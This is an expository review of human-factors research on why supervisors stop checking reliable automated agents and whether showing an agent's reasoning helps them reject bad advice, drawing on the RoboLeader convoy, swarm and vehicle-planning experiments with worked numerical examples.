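The claim about high reliability depends on what the display is for. In the invented table, the display raises correct rejection by 10 percentage points with either swarm. Over 1,000 recommendations, people would catch 30 more of the 70 per cent swarm's 300 errors and 10 more of the 90 per cent swarm's 100 errors. If every error is equally serious, the display is three times as useful with the less reliable swarm.

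The advice makes more sense when judged by whether human review improves accuracy. The supervisor in the table has to catch about 12 per cent of the 70 per cent swarm's errors to make up for the good recommendations she rejects, but 45 per cent of the 90 per cent swarm's. She catches only 40 per cent of the latter without the display and half of them with it. The display therefore adds little accuracy, but without it her review makes the results slightly worse. Hussein and colleagues may have limited their advice to cases where people need to be involved because a designer could otherwise let the 90 per cent swarm act alone and lose only half a percentage point of accuracy.

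The experiment does not directly support the idea that transparency helps more when reliability is high, because transparency and reliability did not interact. It is also weak evidence against that idea, because interactions are harder to detect than average effects. An interaction is a difference between two differences, and in a balanced design with two levels of each factor, its standard error is about twice that of the average effect of transparency. Detecting an interaction as large as that average effect would therefore take about four times as many people. A larger experiment later found that adding transparency did not protect people from accepting a highly reliable agent's errors.

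In their overview, Hussein and colleagues note that increased transparency improved reliance and performance in some studies, but in others it reduced efficiency without significantly affecting other measures of performance. They suspect that display design and people's capacity to process information explain some of the difference.

One response is to vary how much information the agent shows. The overview describes work by Akash and colleagues, who estimated people's trust and workload during robot-assisted reconnaissance missions and adjusted the robot's transparency accordingly. This improved workload and the success and efficiency of the missions. Hussein and colleagues suggest that a system could also respond to signs of over-trust by revealing its weaknesses, though they caution that this could make trust collapse. Such a system would need to estimate over-trust from the person's behaviour,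 because high reliability alone does not establish it. For example, a supervisor who still carefully checks the advice of a swarm that is 90 per cent reliable may not need more information.

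## Why a reliable agent gets checked less

In her first week with a new routing agent, a dispatcher studies all fifty routes and finds two bad ones. She finds one the next week and none the week after. She now expects fewer errors and also has to handle the radio and fuel orders, so she starts glancing at routes instead of studying them, and she misses one that crosses a closed bridge.

Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation*, built a computer model of how people form expectations from a system's track record. In the model, a person remembers each experience with an automated system as a situation, a choice and an outcome. These memories strengthen with repetition and weaken with time, and the person's expectation is an average of past outcomes, weighted by the strength of each memory. The data came from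 a search task in which people chose between help from an automated assistant and a human commander. The assistant pointed to the target at once but was right only 70 per cent of the time, while the commander was always right but took five seconds. The model's estimate of the assistant's reliability was close to the ratings people gave after the same amount of experience.

Recent events count for more in this model, so the dispatcher's expectations depend on when errors happened as well as how many there were. Suppose a memory's strength falls with the square root of its age, and an agent has made one error in its last 100 recommendations. In a simple version of the model, the dispatcher would expect about 95 per cent reliability if the error was in the latest recommendation, and about 99.5 per cent if it was in the oldest.

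### When a check is worth its cost

Checking less may still be the right thing to do. Let q be the chance that a check catches an error, L the loss from accepting a wrong recommendation, and c the cost of checking. With r again standing for the agent's reliability, a check pays when

(1 − r) × q × L > c

The left side is the average loss that a check prevents. Here are its values for a loss of 100, with and without a transparent display that makes checks easier and more likely to catch an error.

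| | Cost of a check | Loss prevented at r = 0.90 | At r = 0.95 | At r = 0.99 | Checking stops paying at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No display (q = 0.8) | 5 | 8 | 4 | 0.8 | r ≈ 0.94 |
| Transparent display (q = 0.9) | 2 | 9 | 4.5 | 0.9 | r ≈ 0.98 |

Without the display, checking is worthwhile when the agent is 90 per cent reliable but not at 95 per cent. With the display, checking is worthwhile at 95 per cent but not at 99. Transparency therefore raises the reliability at which checking stops being worthwhile, but a sensible dispatcher with a reliable enough agent would not read even an excellent display.

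A display will also make little difference if it barely changes q or c. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), people rerouted a simulated convoy with an agent's help. Seeing the agent's reasoning reduced complacent behaviour when they had information only about their current route, but had little effect when they also had information about the alternative route. Perhaps people who could already compare the two routes had less to gain from the agent's reasons.

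The rule ignores the good routes that the dispatcher rejects by mistake after checking, although the formula for team accuracy counts them. It can also mislead her if she applies it to the agent's average accuracy. Suppose the agent is right on 99 per cent of paved routes and 83 per cent of mountain routes, and three trips in four are on paved roads. Its average is then 95 per cent, and at that level checking without the display isn't worthwhile. But checking a mountain route prevents an average loss of 13.6, so she should check every mountain route and no paved ones.

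### Steady automation and divided attention

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the classic experiment on complacency. Forty people worked on a flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for system malfunctions, and the experiment measured how well they caught the malfunctions it missed. The routine's reliability, meaning the share of malfunctions it detected, stayed constant at either a low or a high level for some people and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others.

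After about 20 minutes, people using a routine with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people using one whose reliability changed. When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently whether or not the routine's reliability varied.

The main comparison was between steady and changing reliability, and some people in the steady condition had a routine that was consistently poor. Neglect of good automation therefore doesn't fully explain the result. People may pay more attention when a machine's reliability changes than when its error rate is constant, even if that rate is high.

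Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, attributes complacency to manual and automated tasks competing for attention. An aircraft soon drifts off course if the operator neglects the steering, but usually nothing happens if she neglects the automated task, because the automation is handling it. She therefore shifts her attention to the manual work and has no reason to shift it back. This would explain why people monitored the automation well when they had nothing else to do.

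Competition between tasks can't be the whole explanation, though. In a study reported by UC Santa Barbara, Casner and Schooler asked 16 airline pilots to monitor a simulated routine flight while automation navigated and steered. Monitoring for long periods drained the pilots, and interruptions broke the monotony but also caused lapses. The pilots' minds sometimes wandered even when they were neither drained nor interrupted.

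Reliability doesn't always affect monitoring. In *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019), 96 people watched several automated displays that were 70, 85 and 95 per cent reliable. They divided their attention roughly equally among the displays and detected failures about equally well at each level. A high workload made detection worse, as the attentional account predicts. People overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms, which suggests that errors that raise no alarm are especially hard to catch.

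Under the checking rule, they should have watched the 70 per cent display most closely if the stakes were equal. They may never have learned how reliable each display was. Someone who treats several displays as one system of middling reliability would divide her attention as these people did.

### People miss rare errors because they are rare

People also miss rare things when no machine is advising them. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of trials with a target fell from 50 to 1 per cent.

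*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people shifted strongly towards answering "absent", by about 1.8 standard deviations, but their sensitivity did not reliably change. The direction of the shift was consistent, though its true size is probably smaller because the less precise studies tended to report the largest shifts. Professional radiologists and security officers did not differ significantly from novices.

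Accepting a route is the dispatcher's equivalent of answering "absent", so the meta-analysis fits the idea that a good record mainly shifts her criterion. Caruso and colleagues also found a larger shift when people received feedback after every trial. When targets are rare, most of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, and a dispatcher gets much the same feedback from a long run of convoys arriving safely. The rarity of errors could also help explain why people in the swarm experiments caught a smaller share of them when the swarm was more reliable.

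Adding reviewers may not help. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people labelling images missed 51.1 per cent of targets when 10 per cent of the images contained one, and pooling their judgements did not solve the problem. Majority voting does not help when each reviewer misses more than half the errors. If seven reviewers each miss 51.1 per cent of errors independently, a majority of them will miss about 52 per cent, compared with about 13 per cent if each missed 30 per cent. A company could instead let any one reviewer block a recommendation, which would catch more errors but reject more good recommendations.

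### Is checking less a fault?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 to calling such behaviour complacent. They argued, in a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, that using the word blames operators for missing signals when the real fault may be poor system design. The checking rule supports part of their case. With a 95 per cent reliable agent and no display, the dispatcher in the table does best by checking nothing, even though she will miss every bad route. Whether she is complacent depends on how often she should have checked, which can't be determined from the number of errors she missed.

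*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* modelled a flight simulation with one automated task among several to calculate how often people should check each task. It found that the best way to divide attention was the same however reliable the automation was. This is compatible with the checking rule if a glance takes so little effort that it is worthwhile at every level of reliability. Applied to earlier data, the model showed that people using automation with constant, high reliability monitored it less efficiently. But their efficiency improved over time, so growing complacency was apparently not the reason.

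The best reply to Moray and Inagaki is that people may follow the rule but use wrong estimates, because reliability is hard to judge from a short record. Aerossurance describes a near miss involving railway track workers near Doncaster in 2015. The workers had walked back from their work site once that day without incident while trains were still running, so they assumed they could do it again after lunch.

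Even a long record of correct routes may be too short to justify ending checks. Suppose the dispatcher has seen only correct routes. Without the display, checking isn't worthwhile when fewer than 6.25 per cent of routes are bad, and she needs 47 correct routes in a row to be 95 per cent confident that the rate is that low. If accepting a bad route would cost 10,000 instead of 100, she needs about 4,800. Once she stops checking, her record also becomes less informative, because she counts any bad route that does no harm as a success.

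People may also misjudge the loss from an error. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that when the more valuable targets were rarer, frequency affected people's searching more than reward did. Unequal rewards still helped them find rare targets, so they weren't ignoring the stakes. A dispatcher may also judge the loss correctly for herself but not for others. If her employer counts the convoys she sends out, her job is badly designed, because the time she spends checking can lower her count, while the drivers are the ones who get stuck at the bridge if she misses an error.

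The rule also treats errors as independent, and often they aren't. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of AI agents on long tasks, describes cascades in which one error influences several later events. Suppose a routing agent is right 98 per cent of the time, but its errors come in runs of ten because it sometimes loads an old map. If the dispatcher finds one bad route, she can replace the map and prevent the remaining errors in the run, 4.5 on average. An occasional check then prevents an average loss of 8.8, compared with 1.6 if the errors were independent. If a check costs 5, it is worthwhile only when the errors come in runs.

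People who overestimate q may instead spend time on checks that reveal little. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people overseeing a coding agent were often highly confident while missing silent defects, partly because their checks were too generic.

### Planted errors and practice with failures

If people miss errors because they expect so few, showing them more errors might help. Airports in many countries already do this. Software inserts a fake gun or explosive into the X-ray image of a real bag, and a screener who spots it learns immediately that it was a test. Airports use the system mainly to train screeners and monitor their performance. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested whether planted targets also help people find real ones.

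In their first experiment, 102 students searched for a T among Ls. A T appeared in 10 per cent of the 250 real trials. Adding 50 trials with feedback, in which targets were much more common, improved detection in the real trials. The improvement was about the same whether the extra trials came in one block or were scattered among the others. In a later experiment with 32 students, detection rose from 68.0 to 75.6 per cent. Another test suggested that detection improved because people expected more targets, rather than because of the feedback alone.

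Planted targets might simply make people readier to raise the alarm. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier research that tried seven remedies. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms. Becker and colleagues found no increase in false alarms, but these were so rare that a small increase would have been hard to see. If people raised false alarms on 1 per cent of trials, a greater readiness to raise the alarm that lifted detection from 68.0 to 75.6 per cent would increase false alarms only to about 1.8 per cent.

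Eye tracking gives better evidence of a real improvement. When researchers planted targets, the share of targets that people missed without looking at them fell from 17.8 to 12.5 per cent. People looked first at items resembling the most frequently planted targets, but didn't inspect more items.

Planting errors may only help people find the kind of error that is planted. When students searched for both Ts and Os and every planted target was a T, they became no better at finding Os. Similarly, a dispatcher whose employer plants routes over closed bridges may get better at spotting those but not wrong fuel estimates. The planted errors don't have to be exact copies of real ones, since an earlier experiment with guns and knives succeeded even though the planted examples differed from the real targets. But someone has to anticipate the kind of error. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found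 that catch trials did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen.

Planting errors doesn't make checking more worthwhile for the employer. Suppose an agent is right 99 per cent of the time, and the employer plants nine errors in every 100 routes and penalises the dispatcher for missing them. About 10 per cent of the routes she sees are now bad, so checking is worthwhile for her. But in the table's no-display case, each check on a real route still costs 5 and prevents an average loss of 0.8. Planted errors make sense if she was already checking too little, perhaps because she had misjudged the agent's reliability or the loss from a missed error.

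Practice with frequent errors can have a lasting effect. In experiments Caruso and colleagues describe, a short period of frequent targets with feedback made people readier to report targets, even after targets became rare again. But in a mammography task, exaggerated feedback about misses made people too ready to report cancer. These exercises changed what people expected, which is different from teaching a dispatcher how a route planner fails. The 1993 experiment suggests that changing reliability keeps people alert, but making a good agent worse every ten minutes would sacrifice much of its performance.

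Other attempts to make people search more carefully have mostly failed. Becker and colleagues list several, including making people wait before answering and showing them which parts of the image they hadn't looked at. But when researchers asked people which item most resembled the target, instead of whether a target was present, the effect of rarity disappeared. It came back when people also had to decide whether that item was a target. An employer could likewise ask the dispatcher to name the weakest point of every route, but she would still have to decide whether to send the trucks.

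## How seeing an agent's reasoning helps people reject bad advice

A displayed reason can give a dispatcher information about the specific route she is judging, whereas planted errors change how many errors she expects. Suppose a routing agent recommends moving a convoy from the valley road to the north road. If it gives no reason, she can rely on its record or replan the whole trip herself. If it cites dense fog on the valley road, she can check that claim. A driver radioed ten minutes ago that the fog had lifted, so she concludes that the agent is using an older report and rejects the change.

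The driver's message was already in her log, but she had no cause to think of it until the agent mentioned fog. A reason can therefore be useful even if she already knows every fact in it, because it reminds her of what she knows that is relevant to the recommendation.

Seeing the agent's reasons also lets her judge each recommendation separately. Suppose the agent is right two times in three, so 100 of its next 300 recommendations will be wrong. If she knows only its record, each recommendation has the same one-in-three chance of being wrong. But suppose she compares every reason with her log and finds a contradiction for 80 of the 100 wrong recommendations and 10 of the 200 right ones. A recommendation with a contradiction is then 89 per cent likely to be wrong, and one without is only about 10 per cent likely to be wrong. If she rejects every recommendation whose reason contradicts her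 log, then even with no improvement in the agent, she will correctly accept or reject 90 per cent of its recommendations.

Some errors don't show up in the agent's stated reason. The fog might be real, but the bridge on the north road might be closed. The dispatcher checks the fog, finds that the agent is right about it, and may approve the bad route with more confidence than if she had seen no reason. An agent can also start from correct facts and weigh them badly, for example by treating a ten-minute delay as worse than an ambush.

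### The RoboLeader convoy experiment

US Army researchers developed RoboLeader, a software agent that manages a team of robots for one human supervisor. Wright and colleagues used it in two experiments to test whether seeing the agent's reasons makes people less complacent, by which they meant less inclined to accept wrong recommendations. Each participant supervised a convoy of a crewed vehicle, a drone and an unmanned ground vehicle. Icons on a map marked possible hazards along the planned route, such as fog, a sniper or a roadside bomb. Whenever the convoy approached one, RoboLeader recommended a detour.

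Participants also received text messages from a commander, which confirmed some hazards and reported that others had cleared. If a hazard had cleared, the right decision was to reject the detour. The messages were easy to miss. They came mixed with others meant for different units, at a rate of about one every 30 seconds, while participants searched camera feeds for threats and answered questions about what the convoy had passed. (Three of the 76 people recruited for the first experiment fell asleep during it.)

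Sixty people, with an average age of 21, completed the first experiment in three randomly assigned groups of 20. Each person ran three half-hour missions and received 18 recommendations, of which 6 were wrong. One group saw only that RoboLeader recommended a change of route. Another also saw the reason, such as "due to Potential IED" (an improvised bomb). The last group saw the reason and how many hours ago RoboLeader had received the report behind it.

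People accepted an average of 3.25 of the 6 wrong recommendations when they were given no reason, 1.14 when they were given one, and 2.65 when the message included the age of the report. Accepting 1.14 of 6 means rejecting 4.86, a correct rejection rate of 81 per cent. The table gives the rates for the other results, calculated in the same way, and adds estimates of sensitivity and criterion, which are rough because they come from group averages.

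| Experiment 1 | Correct rejection | Correct acceptance | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) | All decisions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reason | 46% | 93% | 1.4 | 0.8 | 78% |
| Reason | 81% | 91% | 2.2 | 0.2 | 87% |
| Reason and age of report | 56% | 94% | 1.7 | 0.7 | 82% |

Seeing the agent's reason cut the number of wrong recommendations people accepted by about two thirds, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The averages don't show that six of the 20 people who saw no reason accepted all six wrong recommendations, while nobody in the group that saw only a reason did.

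A greater readiness to reject all advice can't explain the improvement. If the people who saw a reason had been no better than the other group at telling good advice from bad, rejecting 81 per cent of the wrong recommendations would have meant also rejecting nearly 4 of the 12 right ones. They rejected an average of 1.1, compared with 0.85 in the group that saw no reason. Seeing a reason improved their sensitivity, or ability to tell good advice from bad, as useful transparency should.

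The criterion also shifted for people who saw a reason. When an agent is wrong a third of the time and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best criterion for someone with a sensitivity of 2.2 is about 0.3, close to the one this group used. The group without a reason used a criterion of 0.8 when the best for its sensitivity was about 0.5, so it accepted advice too readily even allowing for its difficulty in spotting errors.

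Everyone in the experiment, including the people who weren't shown the agent's reason, had all the information they needed to route the convoy correctly. The reason named a hazard that was already on the map, so it must have helped by changing how people used facts they already had. It may have prompted them to check the relevant message from the commander, as the word "fog" prompted the dispatcher to check her log. It may also just have made them stop and think about the recommendation. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

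According to the SAT model, reasons also help people comprehend the situation. Wright and colleagues tested this by asking participants during the missions why they were on their current route. Those who saw a reason scored slightly higher, but the difference could easily be due to chance. A person may be able to catch an outdated report without understanding the wider situation any better.

The improvement didn't noticeably slow participants' decisions, which took about 7.5 seconds with or without a reason. They also rated their workload about the same and spotted as many threats on the cameras. When given reasons, they raised fewer false alarms there, 16 on average instead of 21.

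### Better rejection without more trust

Wright and colleagues expected the reason to raise trust. After the missions, participants answered 12 questions about their trust in RoboLeader, for a total score between 12 and 84. The average was 58.6 with no reason, 54.4 with a reason, and 61.6 with a reason and the age of the report. The group given only the reason caught the most errors and reported the lowest trust. The drop from 58.6 to 54.4 is small enough to be chance, but there was no sign that the reason alone raised trust.

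Participants who saw a reason may have trusted RoboLeader less because they judged it by how often they had disagreed with it. They rejected about 6 of the 18 recommendations on average. If they took every rejection to be an error by the agent, it would have looked right 67 per cent of the time, which was its true reliability. People who saw no reason rejected only 3.6, so the same agent would have looked 80 per cent reliable to them, and 77 per cent reliable to those who saw the age of the report. If so, the lower trust was better calibrated, and it was a result of catching errors rather than a cause.

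In the swarm experiment by Hussein and colleagues, transparency raised trust, and trust based on transparency was correlated with more correct rejections. The RoboLeader result shows that giving a reason can help people correctly reject advice without raising their overall trust. This doesn't contradict the swarm correlation, because RoboLeader participants rated whether the agent was dependable, predictable or deceptive, but not what they based those ratings on. They could have trusted its reasons more but its record less, with no rise in overall trust.

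Participants' ratings of the agent's usability dropped more clearly, from 46.8 to 40.8 out of 56, when RoboLeader gave a reason, and rose to 45.8 when it also gave the age of the report. The version that gave only a reason worked best, but a designer who chose the version users liked most would have rejected it.

### Why the age of a report did harm

Wright and colleagues included the age of a report to encourage people to evaluate the information instead of simply responding, but wrong acceptances more than doubled, from 1.14 to 2.65.

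The researchers had predicted some harm because they thought too much information would overload people. But overload is an unlikely explanation, because the addition was a single number and people who saw it rated their workload no higher than the others did. They also reported less time pressure and less frustration than people who saw only the reason.

Ambiguity is more plausible, and the researchers also favour it in their discussion. Participants learned that the number showed when RoboLeader had received its information, but nobody told them how to use it. A six-hour-old report of fog is probably out of date, but a six-hour-old report of a bomb may not be, since a bomb stays where it is until somebody removes it. Wright and colleagues give one, four and six hours as example ages, and a mission lasted only about half an hour, so any message the commander had sent during it was newer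 than even a one-hour-old report. With ages like these, the number should never have changed the right decision, and it could only distract people from the commander's message, which determined that decision.

If people had to guess what the number meant, some should have guessed well and others badly, and the scores vary in this way. Twelve people in the first experiment made all 18 decisions correctly, including six in the group that saw the age of the report. Two others in that group accepted every wrong recommendation.

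Attention may also have played a part. People who saw both the reason and the age of the report did better on questions about vehicles and bystanders they had passed than people who saw only the reason. Wright and colleagues suggest that the first group was watching the surroundings at the expense of the routes. Ambiguity could have contributed to this, since someone who can't tell what a message implies may leave the decision to the agent and turn to something else.

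With 20 people in each group, the evidence of harm is not very strong. The rise in wrong acceptances is unlikely to be chance, but the fall in total correct decisions, from 87 to 82 per cent, could be. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for the Australian defence department, covers five early studies of agent transparency. In these, showing an agent's reasoning generally improved performance, but further information sometimes made it worse. All the review's examples of worse performance come from Wright's team, so they are not independent confirmation.

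### The second RoboLeader experiment

In the first experiment, participants knew only that the detour was at least as safe as the original route. In the second, another 60 people also saw icons for the hazards on the detour. RoboLeader now gave longer reasons that listed each hazard with a weight, such as a potential bomb (high), a potential sniper (medium) and dense fog (low). The missions again contained 12 right recommendations and 6 wrong ones.

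| Experiment 2 | Correct rejection | Correct acceptance | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) | All decisions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reason | 83% | 69% | 1.5 | −0.2 | 73% |
| Reason | 85% | 68% | 1.5 | −0.3 | 74% |
| Reason and age of report | 75% | 74% | 1.3 | 0.0 | 74% |

When people could see both routes, giving them reasons made almost no difference. They rejected 83 per cent of the wrong advice without being given reasons, but they also rejected almost a third of the right advice. They made more mistakes overall than people in the first experiment, so there was plenty of room for a useful reason to help.

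In the two groups that saw no reason, the extra icons raised correct rejection from 46 to 83 per cent between the experiments, but sensitivity barely changed, from 1.4 to 1.5. People had become much more willing to reject RoboLeader's advice but hardly better at telling when it was wrong. Wright and colleagues at one point call the fall in wrong acceptances strong evidence that knowledge of the surroundings reduces complacency. Their later concession that it is not very informative by itself is the better judgement.

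They also explain why the icons might have had this effect. Participants were deciding whether to reject a detour, and the map now showed two pieces of information about the detour and only one about the original route. Research on choice suggests that when people are looking for reasons to reject an option, they find more of them if they know more about it. A dispatcher who sees two warning signs on the recommended road and one on the current road may keep to the current road without considering how serious each warning is.

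This explains why people were ready to reject the agent's advice, but not why its reasons didn't help them tell good detours from bad ones. One likely explanation is that the second experiment gave people more to weigh. In the first, the agent gave one reason for a detour, and a single message from the commander could refute it. In the second, a person who learned that the bomb threat had cleared might still have had to weigh a sniper on one road against fog on the other. Another likely explanation is that the weights were hard to check. A person could look for a message about the sniper, but no message would show whether "medium" was the right weight for it.

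Decision times are consistent with people struggling to combine the information. Decisions took about 11 seconds without a reason and 12.5 with one, compared with about 8 in the first experiment. People who saw the reason without the age of the report spent longer on the decisions they got wrong than on those they got right (15 seconds against 12), which suggests they weren't just accepting recommendations without thinking.

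Decision times alone are hard to interpret, yet Wright and colleagues rely heavily on them. They treat fast answers as a sign of complacency when discussing deference to the agent, but as a sign of good performance when discussing the routing task. Either can be true, depending on the person. A dispatcher who answers in five seconds may have ignored the agent's reason, or she may have known at once that the fog had lifted.

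The second experiment also gave somewhat more evidence that showing the age of the report encourages acceptance. Wrong acceptances rose from 0.90 to 1.50 when the message included the age, though this could be chance. But in this experiment, people who saw the age also rejected fewer right recommendations, so their total score stayed the same. Seeing it seems to have made them somewhat more willing to follow RoboLeader, which did no overall harm in a group that was rejecting too many recommendations.

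The two experiments should be compared with care because they involved different people, and the second also changed the map, the length of the reasons and the inducement to reject. A fairer test would randomly assign people to see one route or both, and give the same short reason in both conditions. Wright (2016) concludes in *Transparency in human-agent teaming and its effect on complacent behavior*, a doctoral dissertation on the same experiments, that access to reasoning may be "beneficial, but not dramatically so" for people with full information. Even this is generous, given a gain of about one percentage point in correct decisions.

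### Planning missions for drones

RoboLeader made one suggestion at a time, which people could only accept or reject. Another set of experiments gave an agent the larger job of planning missions for several unmanned vehicles. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), the agent offered a first-choice and a second-choice plan for each mission. Participants worked through eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. In three of every eight missions, the agent was wrong because of outside information, such as intelligence or the commander's goals.

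Seeing the agent's reasons should expose this kind of error. If the agent recommends a plan because it is fastest, but the commander's message asks for stealth, the operator can see that the agent is pursuing the wrong aim. Performance, trust and usability ratings improved as transparency increased, while workload and response time did not rise. Mercado and colleagues contrast this with earlier research, in which transparency helped but increased workload and slowed responses.

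Overall performance can rise because people accept more good plans or because they reject more bad ones. If an agent is right in five missions of eight, a gain of 10 percentage points in accuracy could come from a 16-point rise in correct acceptance alone, or from a rise of about 27 points in correct rejection alone. Only the second would show that transparency helps people reject bad advice. Correct rejection is also hard to measure precisely with this design, because each participant saw only three wrong plans at each level.

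The US military research programme IMPACT also studied mission planning, looking at how people can manage mixed teams of unmanned vehicles with an agent's help. The Army researchers concluded from its experiments that people's trust was significantly better calibrated when the agent was more transparent, meaning they accepted its correct plans and rejected its incorrect ones. This agrees with the first RoboLeader experiment, where separate counts of wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected advice show that the improvement came from rejecting more bad advice.

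The planning studies are more useful for judging whether transparency slows people down or adds to their workload. Bhaskara found that it did not seem to affect response time or workload across the early experiments, including Mercado's and Wright's. Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020) later studied both again, along with performance and trust calibration, in a simulated base-defence task in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*. The second RoboLeader experiment suggests a limit to Bhaskara's finding, since longer reasons came with somewhat slower decisions.

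Results on trust and usability differ between experiments. According to Bhaskara, trust in the Mercado experiment rose only when the agent showed its uncertainty as well as its reasoning, whereas in an experiment by Selkowitz and colleagues, showing the reasoning raised trust and adding uncertainty didn't raise it further. Showing uncertainty raised usability ratings in the Mercado experiment but lowered them in one by Stowers and colleagues.

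In the Mercado experiment, people trusted the agent more when it was more transparent, even though it was wrong slightly more often than RoboLeader. This also fits poorly with the idea that people trust an agent less the more of its errors they catch. The difference may be due to the experiments' designs. Mercado's participants each used all three displays and could notice what the fuller ones added, while Wright's each saw one version of RoboLeader and had no other version to compare it with, so they could judge it only by its mistakes.

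### What a reason needs in order to work

An agent's displayed reason helps the dispatcher catch an error only if the reason exposes the error, she has a fact that contradicts the reason, she has time to find that fact, and she draws the right conclusion from it. If each of these steps succeeds 90 per cent of the time, given that the earlier ones have, she will catch 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66 per cent, of the errors. Because the chances multiply, improving the wording of a reason will not help someone who has no time to read it.

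The agent's reason has to make a claim that the dispatcher can check. She can check "Dense fog on the valley road" with a driver or a camera, but "This is the safest route" only restates the recommendation. A weight such as "medium" falls in between. It gives specific information about how the agent decided, but she can dispute it only if she knows what "medium" means and has her own view of how much a sniper should count.

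The supervisor also has to know what follows from the agent's claim. RoboLeader's age of report was accurate and easy to read, but people still had to guess what it implied. A better message would have described the limit of the agent's knowledge in terms they could act on, such as "Does not include messages from your commander since this report". The supervisor would then know what to look for and which source to believe if the agent and the commander disagreed. Training might achieve the same thing if it taught people what to do when a report that looks recent conflicts with a newer message.

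Participants in these convoy experiments had plenty of time to decide. They had 15 seconds to acknowledge a recommendation, and the simulation then stopped until they decided, so nothing happened to the convoy while they searched for a message. An extra second or two would matter little to a dispatcher with trucks on the road, but the experiments can't show how well an agent's reasons help people reject bad advice when delay is dangerous or when many recommendations arrive at once.

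Even with time to spare, people differ in whether they use the agent's reasons. In the second RoboLeader experiment, participants who scored low on a questionnaire about their tendency to be complacent with automation rejected more wrong advice than high scorers in both groups that saw reasons. Without reasons, low and high scorers did about equally well. This would make sense if reasons mainly help people who are willing to question the agent. But one of the comparisons involved only five low scorers, and a direct test of whether reasons changed the gap between low and high scorers found no significant effect.

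Above all, these experiments ensured that people had information independent of the agent's. In both RoboLeader experiments, and in Mercado's, the researchers made the agent wrong by withholding facts from it that they gave to the person. This is a fair model of a supervisor who talks to drivers or commanders that the agent can't hear, but a poor model of one who sees only what the agent sees. If the dispatcher gets her weather from the same faulty feed as the routing agent, and the feed still reports fog on the valley road long after it has lifted, she can't find the error by checking the agent's reason against that feed.

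## What happens when reliability and transparency vary together

RoboLeader was right two times in three throughout both convoy experiments, so people had good reason to read whatever it displayed. A dispatcher whose agent is right nine times in ten has less reason to read its display. Hussein and colleagues varied reliability and transparency together in the swarm experiment and found no sign that either changed the other's effect, but with 32 participants they could easily have missed such an interaction.

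*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, by Isabella Gegoff and four colleagues, reports a much larger test with 193 people, most of them students. On each of 120 missions, participants sent one of two uninhabited vehicles to a search area. A decision aid called the Recommender labelled its preferred vehicle Plan A and the other Plan B. The better vehicle depended on travel time, how easily others could spot it and how much fuel it used. The importance of each factor changed between missions, and hazards on the map could raise or lower a vehicle's scores.

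In an invented mission, time and visibility each count for 45 per cent of the decision and fuel for 10. Vehicle 1 would take 30 minutes and use less fuel. Vehicle 2 is harder to spot and would take 24 minutes, but a storm on its path adds 14, making 38. Vehicle 1 is the right choice because it is better on time and fuel, which together count for 55 per cent. If the Recommender adds only 4 minutes for the storm, it puts Vehicle 2 at 28 minutes and wrongly recommends it. If it adds 10, its total of 34 is still wrong, but it correctly recommends Vehicle 1 as Plan A.

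With medium transparency, people saw only the final figure of 28. With high transparency, they also saw the original 24, the 4 minutes added, and a storm symbol showing that the Recommender had taken the storm into account. The true figure of 14 was on everyone's map, so people could check the aid independently. Both displays gave some of the aid's reasoning. The researchers left out a more basic display because earlier studies had consistently found that it produced poor results.

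The Recommender was 65 per cent reliable for half the participants and 90 per cent reliable for the rest. Reliability here meant the share of missions on which all its information was accurate. It recommended the right plan somewhat more often, because some of its errors, like adding 10 minutes instead of 14, did not affect the choice.

### Fewer lost hits, but no more errors caught

| | 65% reliable | 90% reliable | Medium transparency | High transparency |
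|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Seconds per correct decision | 17.2 | 14.3 | 18.0 | 13.5 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 2.30 | 3.14 | no clear difference | no clear difference |
| Usability (0 to 100) | 56.3 | 68.7 | 60.3 | 64.8 |
| Workload (0 to 100) | no clear difference | no clear difference | 57.6 | 53.0 |

The effect of reliability on hits depended on transparency, which the averages don't show. With medium transparency, people scored fewer hits with the less reliable aid, by roughly 10 percentage points judging from the test results. With high transparency, the gap was only one or two points, which could be due to chance. Gegoff and her colleagues concluded that high transparency had removed the extra underreliance that comes with a less reliable aid.

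That conclusion depends on the experiment's strict definition of a hit. People had to accept a correct plan and also judge the Recommender's information correctly. Someone who accepted Vehicle 1 but overlooked the missing 4 minutes did not score a hit, even though she had relied on the aid correctly.

The strict definition can produce a gap in hit rates between the two aids even if nobody rejects a good plan. Suppose a participant accepts every plan and always calls the information accurate. The 65 per cent aid gives accurate information on 78 of the 120 missions. If it also recommends the right plan on 18 others, her hit rate is 78 out of 96, or 81 per cent. The 90 per cent aid gives accurate information on 108 missions, and if it also recommends the right plan on 4 others, her hit rate is 96 per cent. High transparency clearly helped people recognise what the aid had got right and wrong,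 but it is less certain how much it reduced underreliance.

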